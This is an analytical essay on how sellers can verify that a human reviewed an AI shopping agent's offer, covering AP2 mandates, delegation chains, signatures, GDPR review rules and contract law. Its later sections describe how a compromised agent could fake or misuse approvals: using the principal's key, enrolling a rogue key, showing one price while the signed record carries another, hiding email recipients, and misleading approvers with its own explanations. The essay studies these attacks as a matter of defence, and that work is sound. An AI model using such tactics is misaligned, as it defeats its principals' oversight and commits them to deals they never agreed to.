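AP2 has five roles. The shopping agent finds the goods and makes the purchase, the merchant sells them, a credential provider supplies the means of payment, and a payment processor handles the money. The fifth is the trusted surface, a screen that shows the user what they are about to sign. A language model may handle communication for any role except the trusted surface.

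In the direct mode, the user approves the final terms. AP2's *Flow Examples* give the steps, which would look like this for the valves:

1. The seller signs the terms: 10,000 valves at $41.50.
2. The agent drafts both mandates. Each contains the hash of the seller's signed terms.
3. The trusted surface shows the drafts to the buyer, checks a fingerprint or similar, and asks for consent.
4. The trusted surface signs both mandates.
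5. The agent sends the payment mandate to the credential provider and receives a payment token in return.
6. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandate to the seller, which compares the mandate with its own terms.
7. The payment processor checks that the payment mandate contains the same hash. The seller and the processor then sign receipts.

This is close to a signed confirmation of one offer, but improves on it by having the seller sign first, so the buyer can also prove what the seller offered.

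In the autonomous mode, the user approves constraints and leaves. At 9:00 the buyer might sign "open" mandates for up to 10,000 valves at no more than $43 each, valid until 17:00. These include the agent's public key, so nobody else can use them. When the seller offers $41.50 at 10:00, the agent signs "closed" mandates for those exact terms with its own key and sends them along with the open ones. The seller checks both signatures and then each constraint:

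- 10,000 ≤ 10,000
- $41.50 ≤ $43.00
- 10:05 is before 17:00

The two modes support different parts of the claim that the buyer has considered the offer:

| Claim | Direct mode | Autonomous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Yes, for this purchase | Yes, within the constraints |
| Delivery | Yes, to the trusted surface | No |
| Display | Yes, if the seller trusts the surface | Only of the constraints |
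| Response | Yes, to the final terms | Only to the constraints |
| Review | No | No |
| Decision | To accept this offer | To accept any offer that fits |

AP2 describes the trusted surface as obtaining "informed user consent", but the surface can only show the terms and record the answer. In both modes, the buyer's part ends with a signed mandate. Neither mode lets the buyer sign "no" or "still thinking", so a buyer who never signs a mandate leaves nothing the seller can check.

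The entries for the direct mode also depend on whose key signed. Users may sign with their own key, which a bank or another issuer vouches for, or the company that provides the agent may sign with its key once the user has consented. The *AP2 Mandates Extension*, which adds AP2 to a shopping standard, the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), states that in the second arrangement the business trusts that the platform's signature implies the user's consent. UCP forbids platforms to create mandates without explicit consent, but the seller can't tell from a signature whether the platform obeyed. AP2 also lets one company play all five roles. A valve seller who wants evidence independent of the agent's supplier should therefore insist on a signature from the buyer's own key.

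The autonomous mode also relies on the agent to follow a rule against presenting a second open mandate before it receives a signed rejection of the first. An agent that broke this rule could accept offers from two sellers and commit the buyer to 20,000 valves, and each seller would see a valid mandate. The credential provider might notice because it handles both payments, but the sellers could not.

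A mandate doesn't rule out a later confirmation. In AP2, a seller who is uneasy about an autonomous purchase can return an `unresolved_constraint` error, which brings the user back to the trusted surface to approve the final terms. The purchase then continues in the direct mode.

### Authority inside a company

When the buyer is a company, the seller must also know whether the person who signed the mandate had the power to give it. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system for this. All five authors are executives of ChainIT, the company whose product they describe.

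The company keeps a versioned record of who may act for it, for what purpose, within what limits, and how many people must agree. Someone with authority under that record can grant an agent narrower authority. The grant specifies the version of the record it depends on, the permitted counterparties, the limits per transaction and in total, and the conditions for revoking it.

Blackburn and colleagues propose that an agent act without a human only within set limits. If a transaction falls outside them, for instance because it has a new payee or a higher amount, a person must approve that exact transaction after a biometric check. They say that a human check on every transaction would make the delegation meaningless. The approver must have the authority to make the purchase themselves, and one approval doesn't widen the agent's standing limits. If the head of purchasing approves the valves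 at $415,000, the agent must ask again when the next offer of that size arrives.

They also separate the grant from its present validity. A mandate signed on Monday proves on Friday only that someone granted the authority on Monday. The company may have revoked it on Wednesday. So the company publishes signed statements of what is still valid, and a verifier may rely on one only while:

current time − time of the statement ≤ min(limit for this level of risk, limit in the company's policy)

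Suppose those limits are 60 and 45 minutes, and the last statement is from 9:30. The seller can rely on it at 10:05, when it is 35 minutes old, but needs a new one at 10:20, when it is 50 minutes old. For the riskiest transactions, the verifier has to check the current status directly.

A total budget also needs protection against simultaneous orders. If the agent has $800,000 to spend and two sellers each offer valves for $415,000, each order fits the budget on its own. Two programs that read the balance at once would approve both, for a total of $830,000. Blackburn and colleagues have the system reserve the money before it authorizes a purchase, so the first order leaves $385,000 and the second fails. This is more reliable than AP2's rule about reuse because it doesn't depend on the agent's good behavior, but it only works if every purchase passes through the same system.

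### Passing authority on and taking it back

The buyer's agent may hand part of the work to another agent, perhaps one that specializes in industrial parts. The second agent should never get more authority than the first. South calls this scope attenuation. With each handover, the permissions can only shrink:

| | Highest price | Quantity | Valid until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer to first agent | $43 | 10,000 | 17:00 |
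| First agent to second agent | $41 | 10,000 | 12:00 |

Under these limits, the second agent couldn't accept $41.50 and would have to refer the offer back to its principal, which is, in a sense, another program. The agent may therefore be telling the truth when it tells the seller "I have to ask", even though no human ever hears of the offer.

South describes two ways to narrow a permission. The first agent can ask a central server for a weaker token, which takes time but makes the token easier to cancel later. Or it can use a format such as Macaroons or Biscuits, which lets a token's holder add restrictions without contacting anyone. This is faster, but the buyer then has no immediate way to cancel tokens that agents have already passed along. South calls revocation in such chains a largely unsolved problem. A partial solution is to limit how many times an agent can use a token. If the token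 is good for only one purchase, a late cancellation leaves the buyer with at most one unwanted order. Version 0.2 of AP2 leaves delegation between shopping agents out of its scope.

The seller also needs evidence that each handover took place. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Liu and Yu, 2026) examines chains in which different companies run the agents. In the simplest design, the company running the second agent signs a record that names the first agent as its source of authority. Anyone who steals that company's key can then claim to work for any agent whose records are visible. Liu and Yu have both companies sign each handover, so a thief with only one key can't forge a new handover.

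The extra signatures added little time in a local test of 30 tasks, where Liu and Yu measured an average of 813 milliseconds per task with the full evidence and 771 without it. But a thief who has both keys can defeat the design. The design also shows only who passed work to whom, so a valve seller would still need to see the limits at each step.

### Mandates with fresh approval for some actions

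Ganesan's design for coding agents combines a standing mandate with approval of selected actions. These agents now often hold passwords and access keys that any program on the same computer can read. The design instead gives each agent its own key in secure hardware, managed by a separate program called the authenticator. The agent can ask for a signature but never has access to the key.

A person signs the agent's mandate with an ordinary passkey, using the mandate's hash as the challenge. The mandate lists the services the agent may use, the permitted actions, the actions that need fresh approval, and an expiry date. Each later signature by the authenticator carries two flags, one showing whether the agent is acting within its mandate and the other showing whether a human approved this specific action. When the second flag is on, the person's own passkey signature over that action must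 accompany the authenticator's signature.

For the valves, the mandate might let the agent buy alone up to $400,000 and require approval above that. An acceptance at $39.50 per valve, or $395,000 in total, would carry only the first flag. At $41.50, or $415,000, the authenticator would send a summary to the head of purchasing's phone and sign only after they approved. The seller could tell from the flags which kind of acceptance it had received. This seems more useful than treating all acceptances alike, because it reserves the human's time for large deals and doesn't imply that anyone reviewed the small ones.

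Ganesan hasn't built a full version and reports no measurements. He also says user studies would be needed to find out whether people read such requests carefully. The authenticator would record both denied and approved requests, so the buyer's firm could later show an arbitrator that someone said no. The seller, however, receives a signature only for approved requests.

### What a mandate reveals about a delay

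Suppose the agent writes at 10:05 that it has to ask its principal, and the seller can see its mandate. If the mandate allows $43, the agent could have accepted $41.50 without asking. The agent may still be acting in good faith, because a mandate permits it to accept but doesn't oblige it to, and the buyer may have privately asked to see every offer above $41. But the seller now knows that the delay is a choice and can press for an answer.

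If the mandate limits the agent to $40, the agent's statement is plausible, because only the buyer can accept $41.50. But the agent may have forwarded the offer at once, or it may be holding it until 17:00. The mandate doesn't show which happened, because the buyer signed it before the offer existed.

A mandate's low limit isn't even good evidence that the agent lacks authority to pay more. The buyer could sign one mandate for $40 and another for $43, and the agent could show the seller only the first. In AP2, the agent selects which of its open mandates to present. A valid signature proves that the buyer granted at least the stated authority. To know that the buyer granted no more, the seller would need a complete register of the agent's mandates, or at least the buyer's signed promise that no other exists. Blackburn and colleagues' system has such a register, but it is designed to show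 outsiders only the part they need.

The timing of the mandate's disclosure is also awkward. An AP2 agent sends its open mandate with its acceptance, when the seller no longer has to worry about a delay. In Ganesan's design, the service receives the mandate when the agent registers, before any business begins. That is harmless for a website that stores code, but a valve seller would learn the buyer's limit before the first offer.

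A mandate is also less useful to the seller when the agent refuses an offer than when it accepts one. When an agent accepts within its mandate, the seller has a buyer and no longer needs to know whether the principal read the offer. An agent needs little or no special authority to refuse, so a mandate adds little to what the seller can learn from a refusal.

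## The case that a signature does not show a review

A seller has the most to gain from hearing from a person when the buyer refuses, and a signed confirmation seems to provide that. Suppose the head of purchasing signs "declined" with a fingerprint and the signature passes every check. A sceptic can accept that the signature is valid and still object that the checks show only that the right key was used, when the seller wanted to know whether someone had read the offer and judged it.

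The sceptic's argument has four steps:

1. A valid signature shows that someone or something able to use the key signed certain bytes.
2. A review happens in the approver's mind.
3. The signing device gets the same input with or without a review, namely the hash, the nonce, a touch and a fingerprint.
4. So nothing in the signature depends on whether a review took place.

If the head of purchasing spends an hour comparing suppliers before touching the phone, they sign the same message as if they had touched it by reflex. (Some signature algorithms mix in a random number, so two signatures on one message can differ, but the difference has nothing to do with reading.)

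Schrock accepts that a receipt doesn't establish comprehension, so the remaining disagreement is about how strong a signature is as evidence of a review. A sceptic can easily underestimate this evidence. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the seller initially thinks there is a 50% chance that nobody will open the offer, a 20% chance that someone will answer without reading it, and a 30% chance that someone will review it and answer. If the approver really holds the key, a valid signature rules out the first possibility and raises the chance of a review to 0.30 / (0.20 + 0.30) = 60%.

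Bayes' rule gives the same result in terms of odds:

odds of a review after the signature = odds before × P(signature if reviewed) / P(signature if not reviewed)

With these numbers, a signature raises the odds of a review from 3:7 to 3:2, because it is 3.5 times as likely with a review as without one. That is decent evidence, but the 3.5 comes from the seller's guess about how often people sign without reading, and better cryptography doesn't change it. If the buyer has every offer signed, read or unread, the ratio falls to 1 and the seller's estimate of the probability of a review returns to 30%.

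### A principal who wants to seem attentive

A buyer might well let its AI agent sign offers with the buyer's key, without reviewing them. Most security systems assume that a key's owner wants to guard it, which is reasonable for a bank account because anyone who borrows the key can take the owner's money. In a negotiation, however, the owner may be the one misleading the other side.

If the seller would come down by 50 cents a valve after a considered refusal but not after an automatic one, looking attentive is worth $5,000 to the buyer, and it costs one touch. The buyer has at least three ways to get the signature:

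- **Sign unread.** The head of purchasing declines every first offer as soon as the phone buzzes.
- **Lend the key.** An assistant adds a fingerprint to the phone, or simply learns the PIN.
- **Automate the touch.** A small motor can press the button on a security key, and with many such keys a program on the computer can enter the PIN.

Schrock's draft and HARP are designed to keep the agent away from the key, but they can do little to stop a principal who wants to hand it over. The biometric check that Blackburn and colleagues require for exceptional transactions would make it harder to lend the key, but the principal could still sign without reading as easily as before.

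Lending is risky because an assistant who can decline an offer can usually accept one too, and might commit the firm to $415,000. The firm could reduce this risk by enrolling a separate key that is valid only for refusals. A buyer who signs a refusal of $41.50 without reading it may also lose valves at $15,000 below their limit. That should worry a buyer facing a final offer, but it matters much less if they expect the seller to come back with a better price.

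### Proof of acceptance and proof of adherence

*Anumati* (Kadaboina, 2026) draws a related distinction for agents that accept a service's terms of use, based partly on Kadaboina's experience at a consumer technology company. Kadaboina built a system there that recorded exactly which version of the terms each user had accepted and when. The median user spent under four seconds on the acceptance screen, and the records "proved nothing about comprehension or subsequent compliance."

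Kadaboina calls such records proof of acceptance: a dated record that ties an identity to one version of a document. Proof of adherence is a record, made at each action, of which clause the agent checked, what it decided and why. The proposed protocol produces it in three stages:

1. The service publishes its terms as separate clauses, each a permission, a prohibition or an obligation, with a hash of the whole document.
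2. The agent files a consent record with an entry for every clause, stating whether it understood the clause and whether it disputes it. The service blocks any feature that depends on a disputed clause.
3. Before each action, the agent records the relevant clause, its decision (permit, deny or escalate) and its reasons in ordinary prose.

In a demonstration with two agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the service's terms prohibited combining customer data for behavioural profiling. The calling agent blocked its own request when the stated purpose was profiling and went ahead when the purpose was statistical analysis, recording a reason each time.

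A signed confirmation of the valve offer is proof of acceptance in this sense. Proof of adherence would add an entry such as "$41.50 exceeds the $40 limit for accepting alone; escalate". If the entry was honest, an auditor could tell that the agent had compared the offer with its instructions. But the human appears in these records only as an identifier. "Escalate" records the agent's decision to refer the offer, made before any person had responded.

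Even the evidence about the agent is weaker than it looks. Kadaboina lists understanding as "verified" under proof of adherence, but acknowledges that the agent fills in the "understood" field itself and that a malicious agent could enter "true" and then break the rule. The language model in the demonstration could also produce different entries if run twice on the same terms.

The buyer's firm could instead ask the head of purchasing to write down reasons for each answer. But the agent could draft those too, and a head of purchasing who doesn't read the offers could sign the reasons without reading them either.

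Kadaboina's point about liability is more promising. An agent that acknowledges a prohibition and then violates it leaves evidence of bad faith, which a court can deal with more easily than silence. Similarly, the signed message could include the sentence "I have read this offer and considered it." If that is false and the seller cuts the price because of it, the seller may have a claim for misrepresentation. But the seller would have to prove that nobody read the offer, which is hard without access to the buyer's staff and records. So the sentence would probably restrain a cautious company but have little effect on one that expects never to be investigated.

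### Asking the approver to explain

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) makes the strongest claim about approval, which is that approving AI-written output without comprehension "is meaningless". The paper is about research at companies that develop the most advanced AI, where AI already writes most of the code. It doesn't discuss bargaining, but it describes in detail what evidence of understanding might look like.

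Independent auditors choose and study a piece of work, then call in the people responsible for it at short notice. In a meeting of perhaps ninety minutes, similar to a thesis defence, those people explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it fails. They may use AI to find and display material, but not to analyse it or answer for them. The auditors ask follow-up questions to expose rehearsed answers, and they assess what people understood when they approved the work, so last-minute study doesn't count. If the team fails, any release that depends on the work has to wait.

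Bodkin and colleagues require that, for each important aspect, at least one of those responsible be able to answer, but no one person has to understand everything. This fits a company's purchases quite well, since an engineer may have checked the valves' pressure rating while the finance director checked the price. The head of purchasing's signature could then rest on a real review, even though other people did most of it.

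A seller could try a small version of this by phoning the head of purchasing and asking what is wrong with the offer. But a frank answer might reveal the buyer's limit, and even someone who has read every line might evade the question. The proposed audits are meant to reduce the incentive to cheat by protecting staff from punishment if they fail. A negotiator has money at stake and can't expect the same leniency from the other side.

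An outside auditor might do better by sampling a firm's approvals after the deals have closed and reporting only how many approvers could explain what they had approved. If a quarter of the approvals would fail this check, the probability that 17 random audits would find at least one failure is 1 − 0.75¹⁷, or about 99%. If only 5% would fail, reaching the same probability would take 90 audits. Bodkin and colleagues calculated these numbers for AI research, and nobody has yet tried the audits. A seller could learn about the firm's habits from such a report, but not whether anyone had read this particular offer.

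### How data protection law defines a real review

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. A company could try to escape the restriction by telling an employee to click "approve" on whatever the computer recommends, so European courts and regulators have had to decide what counts as a real review.

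According to Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, the regulators' guidance, last revised in 2018, requires human involvement to be more than symbolic and to come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. Zwenneblog (2022), a Leiden University blog, quotes another passage, under which a decision isn't solely automated if a human assesses the case and takes other factors into account in the final decision. An approver directory and a signature could help prove the person's authority, but they do little to prove that the person was competent or weighed anything.

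The Amsterdam courts applied this test to Uber, which had deactivated drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. The drivers wanted information about the algorithms, but the court read the law as giving them a right to it only if the decisions were solely automated. Uber said that a specialist team investigated each fraud signal and that two employees had to agree before an account was closed. The district court accepted this as meaningful human involvement, according to De Clercq, a Dutch law firm.

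The Court of Appeal disagreed on 4 April 2023. Turner (2023), who assisted the drivers' side, reports its finding that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act". WageIndicator's *April 2023* summary gives some of the reasons. Uber hadn't contacted the drivers personally or heard their side. The court also had no examples or figures for cases in which the team had talked to a driver after a temporary block and only then decided whether to make it permanent. (The summary's last paragraph gives the opposite outcome, apparently the district court's. Eurofound (2023), the EU agency for working conditions, records the same result as Turner.)

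Uber's requirement that two employees agree resembles the two-approver rule in Schrock's receipts. If both employees had signed every deactivation with a passkey, Uber could have proved that two people responded each time. But the appeal court seems to have wanted evidence of what those people did and whether their involvement ever made a difference. A court can look for such evidence across many decisions, but the valve seller has only one offer and one answer.

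Signed records might be more useful in a later dispute. In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million over automated deactivations. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) reports that the authority found a "complete absence of human intervention". Uber plans to appeal. According to Reuters' *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company says it never automated permanent deactivations, while the authority says computers sometimes permanently deactivated drivers with low ratings. A signature from a well-guarded key can help to show whether anyone responded at all.

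The GDPR test, however, protects people from decisions that others make about them and doesn't determine whether two companies have a deal. It therefore requires more of a reviewer than commercial law usually requires of a buyer.

### The reply from contract law

Contract law gives the seller a good answer to the sceptic. Courts generally hold people to what they sign even if they haven't read it, with exceptions for fraud and for some unfair or unexpected terms. Lawyers call this the duty to read, though it only means that signers bear the risk of not reading. If the head of purchasing has authority to buy the valves and signs "accepted" without looking, the firm still owes $415,000. Without this rule, anyone who regretted a deal could get out of it by claiming not to have read the terms.

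Electronic contracts may not need a signature at all. Kadaboina cites section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which a contract formed by electronic agents can bind a human principal who doesn't know about it.

The argument of Bodkin and colleagues applies less well to bargaining than to code review. People review code to catch mistakes, so an approval from someone who doesn't understand the code fails at its main purpose. But the main purpose of accepting an offer is to create obligations, and an acceptance does that even if the person never read the offer.

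Ratification of an unauthorized deal is a partial exception. Suppose the agent is authorized to pay at most $43 but accepts $44, and then asks the head of purchasing to approve the purchase. Under section 4.06 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a ratification doesn't bind someone who didn't know the material facts and was unaware of not knowing them. If the agent's summary gave the price as $42, the buyer may be able to escape the deal. The seller then has a legal reason to care what the approver saw, and a signed hash of the text on the screen would be useful evidence.

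But the exception probably doesn't help someone who approves the purchase without opening the summary, because that person knows they don't have the facts. The rule protects people who were misinformed much more than people who didn't bother to look.

### When binding force is enough

How much the sceptic's objection matters therefore depends on what the buyer signs. Under ordinary contract rules, the four responses work roughly like this:

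| Signed response | Legal effect | What the seller may still want to know |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | The buyer owes $415,000 | Usually nothing |
| Countered at $40 | The seller can accept and hold the buyer to $40 | Whether the buyer would pay more |
| Declined | The offer ends, and the seller can sell elsewhere | Whether the price was the problem |
| Seen but undecided | None | Whether anyone is weighing the offer |

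An acceptance isn't always enough for the seller. Suppose the contract requires the buyer to send technical drawings by Friday so that the seller can machine the valves. A buyer who signed the contract without reading it may miss the deadline. The seller could sue, but it needs the drawings. The more a deal depends on what the buyer does after signing, the more the seller should care whether someone at the buyer's company has read the terms.

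If the seller has another customer waiting, it only needs the buyer to release the valves, and a signed refusal does this whether or not anyone thought about the offer. But a seller deciding whether to cut its price needs to know why the buyer said no, and the signature doesn't show that.

A signed counteroffer is more useful for that decision, because it gives the seller a price it can accept. A buyer who names $40 without thinking may end up paying $40, so they have a reason to think first, though the seller still can't tell whether they did.

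## Can a compromised agent obtain or fake the confirmation?

A signed counteroffer of $40 helps the seller only if the buyer meant to sign it, and the buyer's agent may have interfered. A compromised agent is one that acts against its principal's instructions because of manipulation, a fault or its own aims. The manipulation can come from anything the agent reads, including the other side's messages. Such an agent could make a confirmation misleading in three ways:

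- **The agent signs.** It can use the principal's key, or it has managed to register a key of its own in the principal's name.
- **The principal signs something other than what they saw.** The head of purchasing's screen shows valves at $41.50, but the record they sign says $44.50.
- **The agent uses a valid signature for another offer.** The head of purchasing accepts 10,000 valves once, and the agent presents the acceptance for a second order.

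The seller can catch a reused acceptance because it issues a new number for each approval, and the old signature contains the old number. It can't detect the other two from the signature. If the seller asked for $44.50, a signature on $44.50 matches its copy of the offer, and the seller doesn't know that the head of purchasing saw a lower price.

Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, propose a test that covers all three failures. An approval protects an action only if compromising the agent isn't enough to produce the approval and the approval commits to exactly the action that the software then carries out. The researchers, who work for SportsVision AI, also built Agent Step-Up (ASU) to pass this test. Their results for ASU therefore come from its developers, though they have published the code.

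Each failure needs a different defence:

| Failure | Defence | What the defence depends on |
|---|---|---|
| The agent signs | A key on a device the agent can't reach, and closed enrolment, so that nobody else can register a key for the principal | The agent controls neither the device nor the list of keys |
| The principal signs something they didn't see | A trusted display, which generates its text from the bytes to be signed | The display is honest and the principal goes by it |
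| The agent uses a signature for another offer | The offer's hash inside the signed message, and single use | Whoever acts on the signature checks both |

### A key the agent can't reach

Banks often ask for a password and then a code from the customer's phone. This works because a thief who has the password usually doesn't have the phone. But if a customer types both into a fraudulent page, the thief gets both. Kodathala and colleagues conclude that the number of factors matters less than whether one attacker can get them all.

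By that reasoning, a passkey on the computer where the agent runs isn't independent of the agent, even though it would stop a thief in another country. A passkey on the head of purchasing's phone is independent, provided the agent can't control the phone.

A confirmation given in a chat window is no proof that the principal reviewed the offer, because the agent writes the question and anyone with access to the chat can answer it. Kodathala and colleagues recount a case from *Agents of Chaos*, a two-week study in which researchers tried to mislead AI agents. Two agents rightly distrusted a manipulative email. They then tried to verify their owner by messaging the owner's chat account to ask whether the account was genuine, although it might have been compromised.

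Moving the key to a phone achieves little if the agent can enrol another key under the same name. ASU therefore does not register a principal's first key without a one-time token that reaches the principal outside the agent's channels. In Schrock's receipts, the approver directory that the buyer's firm signs serves a similar purpose. A wrongly enrolled key is probably the hardest failure for the seller to notice. The directory lists the key as the approver's, so a confirmation from the wrong person passes the same checks as a genuine one.

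### Approvals that are too vague

Some systems record only that a person approved the agent's current session or its use of a certain tool. HARP was designed to close the gap this leaves. Kodathala and colleagues simulated four kinds of change or reuse after this type of approval, and every attempt succeeded. None succeeded against ASU, which keeps its own copy of the approved action and carries out only that copy. If the agent later sends different details, ASU refuses the request and carries out nothing. Kodathala and colleagues expected this result, which mostly confirms that the software works as designed.

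Their audit of existing tools is more informative. They examined ten runtimes, the software on which developers build and run agents, testing nine and only reading the code of the other. Some runtimes offer more than one kind of approval, and in eight cases they could measure whether an approval was tied to a particular action. Three passed, one partly passed and four failed. In the four that failed, someone with access to the paused task, or another piece of software in the chain, could change what happened after the approval. In five cases, the software would carry out an approved action twice if someone restored an earlier saved state.

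According to the audit, none of the ten runtimes produced a signed record of an approval that an outsider could verify. Most store the approval as an unsigned flag. This finding comes from studying the programming interfaces, not from an experiment, and the audit left out proprietary products such as Claude Code and Cursor. Developers can add signatures themselves, but a buyer who uses one of these runtimes as supplied could send the valve seller only the agent's claim that a person approved the offer.

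The payment protocol AP2 did much better at tying approvals to actions. Every attempt by Kodathala and colleagues to change what the user had signed in its mandates failed. But AP2's sample approval screen shows the merchant's name, while the mandate refers to a separate identifier, so two merchants could look the same to the user, who could then sign a mandate for the wrong one.

### Why a passkey doesn't show the offer

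When the head of purchasing approves an offer, they read the price on a web page, but the passkey device receives only a hash. The device doesn't display the hash or the offer, so the head of purchasing has to trust the page.

W3C's *Secure Payment Confirmation* (2026), a draft standard for payments in web browsers, gives three objections to putting payment details in a passkey's challenge:

1. The challenge exists to prevent replays, so this is a misuse of it.
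2. Each bank would probably invent its own format.
3. Regulators may want evidence that the user saw the details, and the passkey standard doesn't specify how to display anything in the challenge.

Schrock's receipts use the challenge this way, since it contains the hash of everything the approver signs. Schrock answers the objection about formats by defining a format. The draft also requires the signing software to generate the text it displays from the exact record that was hashed, never from a separately supplied description. The seller can't tell from an ordinary receipt whether the software did this.

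Payment regulators addressed this problem before it arose with AI agents. As Kodathala and colleagues describe them, the European Commission's 2018 technical standards require "dynamic linking" for remote payments. The customer must see the amount and the payee, the authentication code must be linked to both, and changing either must invalidate the code. An ordinary one-time code has no such link, so if the buyer reads one out to the agent, the agent can use it for a different payment.

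Dynamic linking would protect the valve buyer's money quite well. The head of purchasing would see $415,000 and the seller's name, and the agent couldn't use the code to pay $445,000 or to pay someone else. It would protect the rest of the deal less well. The link doesn't have to cover the quantity, delivery date or warranty, so the agent could agree to 9,000 valves for the same $415,000. A negotiator can lose money on any term of the contract, so this gap matters more here than in banking, where the main concern is where the money goes.

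In one simulation by Kodathala and colleagues, attacks succeeded 20% of the time when the approver saw only the payee and the amount, and 6% when the approver saw every detail. The gap might be smaller for purchases alone, since the test also included emails, which have neither a payee nor an amount. The gap also depends on how often the simulated approver is assumed to overlook a change.

### Displays built into browsers and phones

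With Secure Payment Confirmation, the browser, rather than the web page, shows the payee, the amount and the card or account, and asks the user to agree. The passkey then signs data that includes those details. W3C says a malicious website can't bypass this display.

The merchant still supplies the details, so the bank has to compare them with the payment it was asked to make. W3C gives the example of a merchant that requests $100 from the bank but has the browser show the user $1. The signed amount would be $1, and a bank that checks it would refuse the payment.

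This protects people against websites, but W3C's guarantee doesn't cover an agent that has taken over the browser or the computer running it. The draft does address a related problem, which is that some passkeys synchronise between a person's devices. The head of purchasing's passkey might be on their laptop as well as their phone. If the agent runs on the laptop, the phone is no longer the only place where someone can sign. The draft therefore lets the browser add a signature from a second key that stays on one device.

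The standard has moved slowly. W3C (2023) announced in June 2023 that the standard had become a Candidate Recommendation, and linked it to European payment rules. The version of 2 July 2026 is still a Candidate Recommendation Draft. To advance, it needs two independent browser implementations that work interchangeably.

Some Android phones have a display that should withstand much more. The Android Open Source Project's *Protected Confirmation* describes a prompt that runs in the trusted execution environment, a part of the phone isolated from the main operating system. The prompt should remain reliable even if Android itself is compromised. It works like this:

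1. The app gets a nonce from the party that wants the confirmation, here the seller.
2. The protected screen shows a short text, such as "Accept 10,000 valves at $41.50 each, $415,000 in total?"
3. If the user agrees, the phone signs the text and the nonce with a key that it can use only after such a prompt.
4. The seller checks the signature, the key's origin, the nonce and the text.

According to Android Developers' *Android Protected Confirmation*, the text is the only part that the user has confirmed. An app can attach other data, such as the offer's hash, but the seller must not assume that this data matches what was on the screen. Android Developers' *ConfirmationPrompt* suggests that the recipient generate the expected text itself and compare it word for word with the confirmed text. That would be easy for an offer of valves. But the prompt rejects text that is too long, so somebody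 would have to summarize a sixty-page contract before the buyer could approve it this way.

Android's developers at one point marked Android Protected Confirmation as deprecated, a warning to other programmers that it might be removed. According to OmniROM's copy of the change, *Deprecate uses of Android Protected Confirmation*, phone makers had to maintain a lot of device-specific code, and few app developers used the feature. The developers acknowledged that the more common alternatives were less secure. They then reversed the change, which OmniROM's *Revert "Deprecate uses of Android Protected Confirmation"* describes as an "inadvertent partial deprecation".

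The Android Developers site still listed the feature without a deprecation warning in February 2026. But a seller can't count on the buyer being able to use it, because it needs special hardware and may not work while accessibility services such as screen readers are running.

### How much a trusted display helps

Kodathala and colleagues tested the effect of the display using 15 language models from nine vendors as approvers. Some agents already send their approval requests to a model. The models judged 23 harmful requests and 11 harmless ones. They saw each request both as the agent described it and on a card that trusted software had generated from the action itself.

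In one case, the user asked the agent to email a report to their boss. The agent's email also went to an outside address, which its description left out. At their most predictable setting, all 15 models approved the email when shown the description and refused it when shown the card.

| | Agent's description | Trusted display |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 30% | 98% |
| Harmless requests refused | 0% | 16% |

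The 30% figure is a poor measure of how well the models spot trouble, because in three of the eight kinds of attack, including hidden recipients, the agent's description contained nothing suspicious. The models caught none of these attacks from the description and all of them from the card. The experiment shows that a capable approver usually objects to a harmful detail once it is on the screen.

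Most of the refusals of harmless requests were caused by dummy text in the test emails and files, where there should have been real content. The card showed this text, and the models gave it as the reason for 88 of the 103 refusals. Without those 88, the models would have refused about 2% of the harmless requests. The dummy text can't explain the 98% catch rate, which would still have been 92% if every refusal that mentioned the text had been counted as a miss.

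The card did worst, at 88%, when the agent had replaced a value with another plausible one. This is a risk in negotiations, where a price of $44.50 doesn't look wrong unless the head of purchasing remembers that the seller offered $41.50.

The researchers tested no humans. Besides the language models, they used simulated approvers with assumed error rates, and they say none of their results show how often people would catch these attacks. Whether people examine even a truthful display is a separate question.

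The simulations show how an agent's explanation could undo the benefit of a trusted display. In 609 combinations of an ordinary task and an attack, the agent claimed to be doing the ordinary task. When a simulated approver checked the agent's description against that task, the attack succeeded 54% of the time, compared with 3% when the approver checked the trusted card. But the card also included the agent's explanation, in a box marked as untrusted. Against a simulated approver who believed the explanation, the attack succeeded 54% of the time even with the card. Removing the box reduced this to 5%. Language models acting as approvers made better decisions, and removing the box hardly changed those decisions.

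Schrock also lets the agent give a reason for its request, but treats the reason as an unverified claim. The reason must be plain text of at most 280 characters and look clearly different from the action. If a purchase needs two approvers, such as the finance director and the head of purchasing, both must get the same reason, so that the agent can't tailor it to each of them.

A comparison by Kodathala and colleagues seems to count against using a phone at all. They tested ASU, where the user approves on a phone, against a trusted display on the agent's own computer, and found that the phone added nothing measurable. The two gave the same result in 137 of 140 sets of simulated trials, and the other three differed because only ASU offered to approve similar actions in future.

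However, none of the experiments let the attacker tamper with the computer's display, so they could not show whether the phone was useful. The version without a phone produced no signature. That might be good enough for a buyer who only wants to control their own agent, but the seller would have nothing to verify.

### A proof and its three assumptions

Kodathala and colleagues also wrote a mathematical model of ASU and checked it with Tamarin, a program that analyses security protocols. In the model, the agent chooses every action and explanation, sees every signature, and can send any message to the system. Under the assumptions below, Tamarin established that:

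- ASU carries out an action only if the person has approved that action;
- one approval leads to at most one execution, except where the person has explicitly allowed similar actions;
- an outsider with the person's public key can verify that their device signed exactly this action.

Altogether, the authors put 53 statements to Tamarin about ASU and some deliberately weaker designs. All the answers were as expected, including those for statements that should have been false. The proof that the person approved the action rests on three assumptions:

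1. The person decides from the trusted part of the card, not from the agent's explanation.
2. Only the holder of the device can enrol the person's first key.
3. The page that requests the signature shows the same action that the device then signs.

With any one of these removed, Tamarin found a way for the agent or the page to get approval for an action the person hadn't agreed to. If the agent's explanation mentions a $5 payment but the card shows $500, a person who relies on the explanation will sign for $500 while thinking they have approved $5.

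The seller needs only the assumption about enrolment to prove that the head of purchasing's device signed a record for $44.50, but needs all three assumptions to prove that the head of purchasing agreed to that price. An arbitrator might therefore face a valid signature and a head of purchasing who truthfully says they saw a different price. Tamarin can't determine whether the page displayed the signed price that day.

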